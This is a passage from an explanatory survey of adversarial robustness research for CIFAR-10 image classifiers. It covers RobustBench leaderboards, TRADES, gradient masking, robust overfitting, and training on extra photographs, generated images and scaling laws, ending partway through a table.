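Let α be 0.6, and suppose the only possible labels are "cat" and "dog". On a clean picture of a cat, the robust network gives "cat" a probability of 0.45 and is wrong, while the ordinary one gives it 0.95. The average is 0.65, so the mixture is right. Suppose an attacker then alters the picture so that the ordinary network gives "cat" a probability of 0. If the robust network still gives "cat" 0.9, the average is 0.54 and the answer remains "cat". If it gives "cat" only 0.7, the average falls to 0.42 and the attack succeeds, although the robust network alone would have been right. The mixture therefore gains clean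 accuracy but loses some robustness.

Bai's team improved on a fixed average in two ways. Their 2023 model has an additional network that adjusts the mixture, while their 2024 model, MixedNUTS, needs no further training and combines the outputs nonlinearly. Croce and colleagues list both, along with a robust network of the same design as the robust half of the mixtures:

| Model | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
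|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 alone | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| Mixed classifier, 2023 | 95.23% | 68.06% | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS, 2024 | 95.19% | 69.71% | 83.08% | 41.80% |

On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 1.9 points more clean accuracy than the single network and 1.0 point less robust accuracy. The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, where it gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. However, it has to run two large networks on each image. By robust accuracy, MixedNUTS ranks below the single network on both datasets, though most users would probably prefer it.

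Robust models can be poorly calibrated as well as less accurate on clean images. A well-calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Croce and colleagues checked calibration across their model collection and found that confidence and accuracy differed by 4 points on average for the ordinary network. For robust models, the difference averaged 21 points and reached 70 in one case, mostly because the models were less confident than they should have been. Rescaling the outputs removes much of this error, but not all. Robustness also varies between classes, and accuracy on pictures of deer falls especially far under attack.

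### Other kinds of change

A model that ranks high at 8/255 may still do poorly on images changed in other ways. Croce and colleagues report that on 1,000 images with the thickest simulated fog, the ordinary network had 74.4% accuracy, while three adversarially trained networks had between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of weather, blur and noise. RobustBench has separate leaderboards for these changes and for attacks that limit the total size of a change, but each leaderboard covers only one kind of change.

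*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Some attacks limit the pixel changes in different ways, while others shift colours, move pixels slightly or exploit JPEG compression. The benchmark has the same entry rules as RobustBench. Every model was tested against some attacks it had not been trained on.

An accuracy of 30% may be good against a strong attack but poor against a weak one. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a small network trained against that same attack, and multiply by 100. They call the result the competitiveness ratio. If the model has 30% accuracy and the small network has 60%, the ratio is 50.

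The best model's average ratio was 67.76, but when each model was scored on its worst attack, the highest ratio was only 3.30. Since a specialist can't exceed 100% accuracy, the model with that score had at most 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack, while random guessing among ten classes gives 10%. The attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. The average describes a model's general robustness better, because one strong setting among 180 is enough to ruin a worst-case score, but an attacker who can choose freely would use that setting.

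Some methods that work at 8/255 helped less here. In separate training experiments, smaller networks usually had higher ratios than larger networks, which seemed to adapt too closely to the attacks used in training. Adding a million generated images raised the average ratio but made little difference to the worst case. Longer training also raised the average but lowered the worst case. Dai and colleagues did not test any models from 2024, so the current leaders may do better, although none of their training is designed to resist pixel shifts or colour changes.

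### Is AutoAttack the wrong test?

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong because a simple program can detect them. The detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image down into coarse and fine patterns, measures the strength of each pattern, and learns which combinations are typical of altered images.

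They attacked an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and gave the results to the detector. With one common type of learning algorithm, and only the images to go on, it performed as follows:

| Attack | Success against the network | Attacked images missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 42.7% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% |

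DeepFool and the version of Carlini and Wagner's attack used here search for a very small change that alters the label, so there is little for the detector to find. Most of AutoAttack's methods may use the whole perturbation budget even when much less would be enough. FAB is the exception, but it runs only on images for which the earlier attacks failed, and against an ordinary network there are almost none.

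The experiment shows that AutoAttack's images are easy to recognise, but not that the detector makes a network safe. An attacker who knew about the detector could use DeepFool, or design an attack to fool both the network and the detector. The published score also implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of unaltered images, if the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered ones. Rejecting those images would reduce clean accuracy by about as much as adversarial training does on average.

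AutoAttack doesn't need to be hard to detect, because RobustBench aims to find out whether any allowed change can fool a model. Detectability matters more to someone who wants to know how a complete system would perform. Lorenz and colleagues worry that such a severe benchmark could hold back methods that are useful in practice, which might include a detector that needs little compute.

They also question whether CIFAR-10 results apply to larger images. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images, compared with 4.3% at 64 by 64. These figures again come from an ordinary network, so they don't show that the ranking of robust models would change, but RobustBench's own tables hint that it might. A method by Peng and colleagues ranks fourth for CIFAR-10 but only 17th for ImageNet, where the leaders use a different family of designs. However,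 Peng's ImageNet network is also much narrower than the CIFAR-10 one, which could explain some of the difference.

Croce and colleagues had already conceded part of this in their paper, writing that a good result on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in the real world, where attacks are often more complicated than small pixel changes. They consider small pixel changes realistic when an attacker can submit an image file directly. They also point to other uses of robust networks, such as adapting them to new tasks or making their decisions easier to interpret.

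### How current the list is

The leaderboard grew quickly at first, from 45 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in late 2020 to about 63 in 2021. Bunzel counted 98 in 2026, none from after 2024. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, listed 31 March 2025 as the date of the latest change to the benchmark's code.

RobustBench's lack of newer entries seems more likely to be due to few submissions than to neglect by the maintainers. Developers submit models by opening requests on GitHub, and only six requests of any kind were open in August 2025. Perhaps fewer teams are trying to set records on CIFAR-10, or teams no longer bother to submit their models. Either way, the lack of newer entries doesn't prove that robustness stopped improving in 2024. For a defence published since then, the only available score may be the one its developers measured themselves.

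## From 44% to 66% with better training and more photographs

Between 2017 and October 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04% to 65.87%. Researchers still used adversarial training, as Mądry had, but they changed the loss, stopped training earlier, enlarged the networks and added half a million photographs. Most papers combined several of these changes, so it was hard to tell how much each contributed.

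### TRADES

An attacked image can end up with the wrong label because the classifier was wrong about it from the start, or because the attacker found a change that works. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, count these cases separately. Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that lie so close to the boundary with another label that an allowed change can carry them across. Together they make up the robust error:

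$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

RobustBench's figures give Mądry's network a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of at least 43.1%. More than three quarters of its known failures are therefore on images it classifies correctly when nobody attacks.

Mądry's loss looks only at the attacked image and does not distinguish between the two errors. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, has a term for each:

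$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, to compare the network's probabilities for the clean image, $p(x)$, with those for the attacked one. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. PGD searches for the δ that makes the divergence largest. It must start from a slightly altered image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

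Suppose a network gives a clean picture of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and an attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, so the network still answers "cat". The cross-entropy term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so the loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6. With β = 6, more than 90% of the loss comes from the change in the probabilities, so training will mostly reduce that change.

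The weight β therefore sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with different values and tested it with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

They also give an example in which the conflict is unavoidable. Each image is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes exactly as wide as the attack budget. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right on clean images, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always reach the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack can make it worse. The example proves that a trade-off can exist, but it doesn't prove that one exists for photographs, because the attacker also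 changes the true label, which the CIFAR-10 setting assumes cannot happen.

Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 with β = 6 for their main CIFAR-10 result. Its clean accuracy was 84.92%. With a perturbation budget of 0.031, its accuracy was 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000 steps. AutoAttack later lowered its robust accuracy to 53.08%, so even the 1,000-step attack had overestimated it by about 3.4 points. The same 20-step test had overestimated the robust accuracy of Mądry's network by 3.0 points, so TRADES's lead over that network hardly changed, from 9.6 points under PGD to 9.0 under AutoAttack.

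### Gradient masking in TRADES

TRADES rewards a network for giving similar answers to clean and attacked images. A network can earn this reward by resisting attacks, or by making its gradients so erratic that the training attack finds nothing harmful. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, showed that the latter does happen. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 several times with identical settings (β = 3 and 256 images per batch), changing only the random seed. Two of the runs ended as follows:

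| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The masked network has the higher accuracy under PGD, but Square Attack breaks far more of its images than PGD does, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Li and colleagues tested for this gap, counting a run as masked if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack.

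On CIFAR-100, all ten runs with β = 1 met this criterion, compared with seven of ten with β = 3 and none of ten with β = 6. Smaller batches made masking more common. With 128 images per batch, it occurred in all ten runs at β = 3 and in one of ten at β = 6. Lower learning rates, meaning smaller updates to the weights, made it less common. Masking was much less frequent on CIFAR-10, where it occurred in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none of six at β = 3 or β = 6.

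The published TRADES network used β = 6, and its 53.08% accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, so there is little reason to doubt that figure. Gradient masking is a greater danger for developers who build on TRADES and monitor it with PGD. They usually keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, and masking raises that accuracy. Six runs without masking are weak reassurance, since they are compatible with a true masking rate of up to 39%.

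The failure resembles what happened to the FGSM-trained networks. In some epochs, the masked network was more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones. Some runs recovered without intervention after a sudden large update to the weights. To imitate this, Li and colleagues check after each epoch how much further the loss could rise, according to the gradient, at the point where PGD stopped. If the value is too high, they add random noise to the images in the next ten batches. On the seeds that had produced masking, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, the same as in regular runs.

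Other variants of adversarial training have similar problems. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained a large network with MART, which treats misclassified training images differently from correctly classified ones. The network's accuracy was 71.1% under 20-step PGD but only 60.6% under their stronger set of attacks.

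### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that adversarially trained classifiers get worse on test images when training continues for too long, which rarely happens with ordinary image classifiers. In a repeat of Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy under 10-step PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the learning rate was first cut at epoch 100, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training. Meanwhile, the loss on attacked training images kept falling, which means the network was learning to resist attacks on those images at the expense of ones it had not seen.

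This is called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it also affects networks trained with multi-step attacks. Rice and colleagues observed it on four datasets. When they continued training a published ImageNet network, its accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

The remedy is to keep an earlier checkpoint. Holding out 1,000 training images is enough to choose a good one without cheating by using the test images. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run.

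Early stopping explains much of the success of TRADES. The published network came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end, accuracy under PGD fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 57.7% under the attack Zhang's team used, about a point more than TRADES. On RobustBench, PGD training with early stopping scores 53.42% and TRADES scores 53.08%.

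That comparison is not quite fair to TRADES, because the plainly trained network on the leaderboard is a WideResNet-34-20, twice as wide as the TRADES network. Gowal and colleagues later trained both methods on the same WideResNet-28-10, with early stopping for each. Plain training gave 50.80% robust accuracy and TRADES 51.91%, which they take as evidence that plain training is not just as good. But TRADES led by only 1.1 points, compared with its earlier nine-point lead over Mądry's network, and its clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower. Plain training also reached 51.81% when they raised the budget used in training from 8 to 9.6.

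Many of the gains claimed between 2017 and 2020 look doubtful in this light. In RobustBench's table of late 2020, eleven entries, all trained without extra data, lie between Mądry's network and the early-stopped one. Five of them score below the 50.80% that Gowal's team got from plain training on a fairly small network. Changing a routine setting can also shift a score by as much as the claimed improvements. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in two sudden cuts reduced the same baseline from 50.80% to 47.49%. A new method that beats an old score by two or three points may therefore do so because of a better-chosen schedule or checkpoint.

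*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced a different remedy. Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{\|v\| \le \gamma \|\theta\|} \ \rho(\theta + v).$$

Here ρ is the loss on attacked images and $v$ is a small change to the weights, commonly limited to γ = 0.005, or half a percent of their size. Before each update, the program finds a $v$ that raises the loss, computes the update at the shifted weights, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards weights where the loss stays low under small changes, and such weights tend to do better on new images.

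On a WideResNet-34-10, the method reached 56.17% without extra data, about three points more than TRADES on the same design. The gain was smaller with 500,000 extra photographs, where a network trained with the method reached 60.04% and the best earlier network of its design had 59.53%. According to *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), the method helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, which would explain why it adds so little when a network has more images to learn from. The paper also reports that perturbing the weights too strongly makes the network less robust.

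### Why robustness needs more data

Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, blanking out part of each training image, and blending pairs of images. None of these clearly improved on early stopping. Training on extra photographs did, and it raised the accuracy of their best ResNet-18 checkpoint under PGD from 53.3% to 59.8%.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had given a theoretical reason to expect this. They studied a simple model of data in which every pixel carries a faint hint about the label, hidden in noise. Take pictures with 10,000 pixels, each of which averages +1 in pictures of cats and −1 in pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 10. The classifier averages its training pictures, after reversing the sign of the dogs, and uses the result as a weight for each pixel. It multiplies every pixel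 of a new picture by its weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the sum is positive. An attacker may change each pixel by 0.25. The expected accuracies are:

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With a single training picture, the weights are mostly noise. The noise does limited harm on a clean picture, because some errors raise the sum and others lower it. For a cat, the sum averages about 10,000. But an attacker can change every pixel in whichever direction lowers the sum, so the errors add up instead of cancelling, and the sum falls by about 20,000. With ten training pictures, the weights are less noisy, and the same attack lowers the sum by only about 6,600.

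In general, if $n_0$ pictures are enough for decent clean accuracy, good robust accuracy takes about

$$n_0 \cdot \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d/n_0}$$

pictures, where $d$ is the number of pixels. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no training method can avoid this growth, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Photographs do not follow such a simple model, so the proof does not carry over to CIFAR-10, but their experiments on image datasets showed a similar gap.

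Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for two simple kinds of data, more training examples can widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers' error rates on clean test data. This doesn't rule out a benefit for robustness, because the gap also grows when both classifiers improve but the ordinary one improves faster.

### Half a million photographs without labels

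Collecting hundreds of thousands of new labelled images would be expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues argued in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the new images don't need human labels. Robustness requires a classifier's answer to stay the same near each image, and training can encourage this without knowing the right answer. The divergence term in TRADES doesn't use the label. The rest of the loss does, but ordinary classifiers, though not robust, are accurate enough on clean images to supply it.

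The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10's creators had selected their images by hand. Carmon and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They then took the 50,000 highest-scoring photographs for each of the ten classes, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image.
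2. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a label to each of the 500,000 photographs.
3. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES on these photographs and the original 50,000 images.

The network had 89.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.5% under a PGD attack tuned against it. The published TRADES network scored 55.4% under attack in the same comparison. In later tests with AutoAttack, the new network scored 59.53%, about 6.5 points above TRADES. It was also somewhat smaller than the TRADES network and nearly five points more accurate on clean images.

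Extra photographs do not make a network robust without robust training. When Carmon and colleagues used the same 550,000 images for ordinary training, clean accuracy was 96.4% and accuracy under attack was zero. The labels do not have to be perfect. On a dataset of house numbers, with an attack budget of 4/255, adding 531,000 images with machine-made labels raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% for the true labels. On CIFAR-10, robust training with extra photographs labelled by a classifier that had seen only 8,000 labelled images beat robust training on all 50,000 labelled images without extra photographs.

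The choice and number of photographs matter more. A fifth of the photographs gave roughly half the gain, and a set with half random images still helped, though less. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached the same conclusion with photographs from the same collection. Its network scores 56.03% on the leaderboard.

In 2020, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive labels and images. Robustness researchers kept using the photographs already selected from it, but later teams could no longer get new ones from the official source.

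### What each ingredient added

Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 150 robust networks to find out which changes helped. They started from plain PGD training of a WideResNet-28-10 with early stopping and usually changed one thing at a time. In the table, "extra photographs" means the 500,000 that Carmon's team had selected, except in the row that tests a new selection.

| Change | Without extra photographs | With extra photographs |
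|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Weight averaging | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| SiLU activation | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | +2.1 | — |
| Extra photographs make up 70% of each batch, not 50% | — | +1.0 |
| New selection of 500,000 photographs | — | +0.7 |

For weight averaging, the program sets the averaged weights θ′ to τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ after every update, with τ close to 1. The averaged network reached higher robust accuracy and stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping time mattered less.

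SiLU replaces the ReLU's sharp corner with a smooth curve, $z/(1+e^{-z})$. Smoothness is probably not the whole reason for its success, because other smooth functions did not help consistently. A popular explanation was that smooth functions give the training attack better gradients.

A classifier sometimes mislabels the extra photographs, and label smoothing should make these errors less harmful. Gowal and colleagues tried it separately on the original and the extra images and saw no improvement. The new selection of photographs, with labels from another classifier, helped a little.

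These gains are several times larger than the variation between runs, since ten repetitions of the baseline had a spread of about 0.2 points. But for each of the other settings, Gowal's team trained two networks and kept the one that did better on held-out images, which gives each change a slight advantage over the averaged baseline. The individual gains are therefore less certain than their combined effect.

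The final networks combined TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU with a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights, over seven times as many as the baseline. With extra photographs, this network reached 91.10% clean and 65.87% robust accuracy. Without them, it reached 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy, and was still more robust than several earlier networks that had used extra data.

These results make it possible to divide the rise from 44% to 66% into method, data and network size:

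| Step | What changed | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's network, WideResNet-34-10 | — | 44.04% | — |
| Early stopping and other training settings, WideResNet-28-10 | Method | 50.80% | +6.8 |
| 500,000 extra photographs | Data | 58.41% | +7.6 |
| TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a new mix of photographs | Mostly method | 62.76% | +4.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Network size | 65.87% | +3.1 |

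Better training methods account for about 11 of the 22 points, extra photographs for 8 and larger networks for 3. More than half of the gain from training methods was possible with Mądry's own loss, using better settings and an earlier checkpoint. These shares are approximate because the effect of each change depends on the others. Extra photographs added 7.6 points to the baseline but 8.7 to the final network, so a large network seems to gain more from them. Part of the 4.4 points also came from the data, since replacing Carmon's photographs with the new selection raised the largest network from 65.06% to 65.87%.

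Adding more photographs from the same source eventually stopped improving robustness. In tests with plain PGD training, Gowal and colleagues got 57.29% with 200,000 newly selected photographs, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. They had ranked the photographs by how confidently a classifier assigned them to one of the ten classes, so each larger set included less suitable ones.

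## From 66% to 74% with generated images, and the estimated limit near 90%

After 2020, researchers turned from extra photographs to images made by generative models. These images, along with better training and more computation, raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.87% in 2020 to 73.71% in 2024.

### A million generated images

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues first tried editing the existing training images with CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a piece of another. Rice's team and others had found that such edits didn't help adversarial training, but Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix helps when combined with weight averaging. Averaging works best when the networks being averaged are about equally good, and CutMix largely prevents robust overfitting, which makes the networks from later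 in training worse. CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 54.44% to 57.50%, and of a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.17% to 60.07%.

They then added the 500,000 photographs that Carmon's team had selected. With CutMix, the larger network reached 66.56% robust and 92.23% clean accuracy, a new record. On the smaller network, CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06%, probably because the network was too small to benefit from so much varied data.

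Finally, they replaced the photographs with a million images from a diffusion model called DDPM. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new one by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DDPM was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With its images and CutMix, the WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20% robust and 88.54% clean accuracy. The photographs had given accuracies 2.4 and 3.7 points higher, although there were only half as many of them.

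*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) nearly closed the gap in robust accuracy with networks trained on extra photographs, by training for 2,000 epochs with 100 million images generated by a DDPM. Its WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10% robust accuracy and 88.74% clean accuracy. A small ResNet-18 trained the same way reached 58.50% robust accuracy, more than the best 2020 network trained without extra photographs.

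### How a generator can add anything

The generator learned from the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so its output adds no new information about cats or ships. But adversarial training overfits to those 50,000 images. The generator learns how the images vary and produces many new ones, and the classifier has to keep its answer the same under small changes to each one.

This works only if the new images aren't near-copies of the training images. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images of each kind and, for each one, looked for the most similar image in the training set, the test set and the other new images. Ideally, the new images would be as close to the test set as to the training set.

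| Source of new images | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image | Closest to another new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 84.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| BigGAN, an older generator | 11.5% | 10.5% | 78.0% |
| DDPM | 21.8% | 20.2% | 58.1% |
| Selected photographs | 30.1% | 29.2% | 40.7% |

CutMix images stay close to the training images they are made from. BigGAN's images mostly resemble one another, so they are either unrealistic or too similar. DDPM's images come closest to the photographs.

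Gowal and colleagues also worked out conditions under which generated images are as good as real ones. The classifier that labels the images must be accurate, and the generator must almost never produce an image that fools it but have some chance of producing every realistic image. These conditions are enough for a network of unlimited size. In a real network, some of the limited capacity is used up on unrealistic images, so the generated images must also be distributed much like real ones.

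They tested this with a crude generator. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of its 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 random images from it. The results were extremely blurry, but making them one fifth of the training mix still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Ten runs without generated images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so the gain is probably real.

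Generated images can also help when a less accurate classifier labels them. The usual labelling classifier was right on 95.68% of test images. With one that was right on only 74.47%, a WideResNet-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, 3.7 points more than without generated images.

### Better images and longer training

Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. A network called Inception turns each image into a list of features, and the FID compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of these features for real and generated images:

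$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images, and the same mean but a standard deviation of 1 in generated ones, the FID is 1 because the generated images are right on average but too similar to each other.

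In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced DDPM's images with those of a newer diffusion model, EDM, and changed little else. People can't tell the two models' images apart, but EDM had a better FID, 1.82 compared with 3.28. EDM also generates images of a specified class, so no classifier has to label them afterwards. With 50 million EDM images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy, both over four points higher than Gowal's network of the same design. It also beat every network trained on extra photographs.

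To isolate the effect of quality, Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps in which EDM removes the noise. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on a million images of each kind:

| Steps | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% |

Most of the gain comes from replacing bad images with decent ones. The differences between the last three rows are small, though larger than the 0.12-point standard deviation that Wang and colleagues measured over five runs.

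FID is an incomplete measure of how useful generated images are for training robust models. Gowal and colleagues had also tried StyleGAN2, a different type of generator. Its FID of 2.57 was better than the 3.15 they measured for DDPM, but its images gave 58.17% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% for DDPM's. They suspected that StyleGAN2 had memorised some of its training images.

More generated images help up to a point. In 400-epoch runs, the WideResNet-28-10 reached 54.37% without generated images, 58.85% with 100,000, 62.76% with 500,000 and 64.53% with 50 million. However, these runs were too short to use the largest sets in full. Each epoch had 50,000 images, of which at most 40,000 were generated, so a run could use no more than 16 million of the 50 million.

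Large sets of generated images make longer training useful. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, it peaked before epoch 100 and had fallen by more than nine points by epoch 400. Generated images thus remove robust overfitting, and much of the improvement comes from the extra training time.

Peng and colleagues improved the network's design instead. *Robust Principles* (2023) reports that their design rules added one to three points across several training methods and network sizes. A modified WideResNet trained by Wang's method raised the record by less, to 71.07%.

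### Is this still "no extra data"?

Papers usually report these networks as trained without extra or external data. That is fair in one sense, because the CIFAR-10 generators learned only from the original 50,000 images. Nobody had to collect more photographs, and other teams can repeat the work without 80 Million Tiny Images.

Whether generated images count as extra data depends entirely on what the generator was trained on. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs taken from ImageNet, Wang and colleagues trained one classifier with images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and it reached 23.40% robust accuracy. Another classifier used images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet and reached 31.30%. The second generator passed on information from photographs outside TinyImageNet, and a leaderboard that records only the classifier's own training images would miss this.

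Even for CIFAR-10, the label covers networks trained with very different amounts of generated data. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with CutMix and no generated images has 60.07% robust accuracy. The record network of 2024 trained on 300 million different generated images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. Comparisons would be fairer if networks trained on generated images had a separate category that listed the number of images and the generator's training data.

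### A scaling law with image quality

If more images, better images and larger networks all help, a team with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and training data. Such formulas, called scaling laws, were already common for language models, but theirs also includes the FID of the training images.

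They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million weights. The training images came from three generators run at different settings, which gave seven levels of quality with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Each run used between 5 and 100 million images, nearly all of them only once. With $N$ for the number of weights and $D$ for the number of training images, the main formula and its fitted constants are

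$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third remains no matter how large both become, and only better images reduce it. The negative exponent in the second term means adding images helps less when the images are poor.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted most of the constants to 40 runs with the best images, then fitted the two FID exponents to runs with three other sets. The formula also predicted the losses well for two sets left out of the fit. It predicted them badly for the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54, so they built a second formula in which poor image quality limits the benefit of adding more images.

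The loss here is the TRADES loss on test images under 40-step PGD. To turn it into robust accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their results:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

Their largest network, trained later, is a useful check. It has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images with an average FID of about 1.75. The three terms are 0.059, 0.074 and 0.564, which gives a predicted loss of about 0.70 and a predicted accuracy of about 73.5%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. Accuracy is usually about a point lower under AutoAttack than under this PGD test, so the prediction was roughly one point too low. More than 80% of the predicted loss comes from the third term, which neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality would reduce.

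### Smaller networks, more images

A training run with ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss takes about $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, so a team can halve the number of weights and double the number of images without using more computation. The exponents 0.24 and 0.23 are almost equal, so the numbers of weights and images should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, the network should have about ten times as many weights and train on about ten times as many images.

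By this standard, Wang's network was too large. It had 267 million weights and trained on about 100 million images, counting repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has only 79 million weights, on about three and a half times as many images. It reached 71.59% robust and 93.11% clean accuracy, and needs less than a third as much computation as Wang's network to classify an image. Some of the 0.9-point gain in robust accuracy may come from better images, since two of their three generators had a lower FID than Wang's.

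The record network, a WideResNet-94-16, is larger than Wang's because its budget was about seven times as large. It reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. About a third of the gain over Wang's 70.69% was thus available without extra computation, and the rest took the larger budget. The main steps since 2021 were:

| Year | Extra images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
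| 2021 | 500,000 photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
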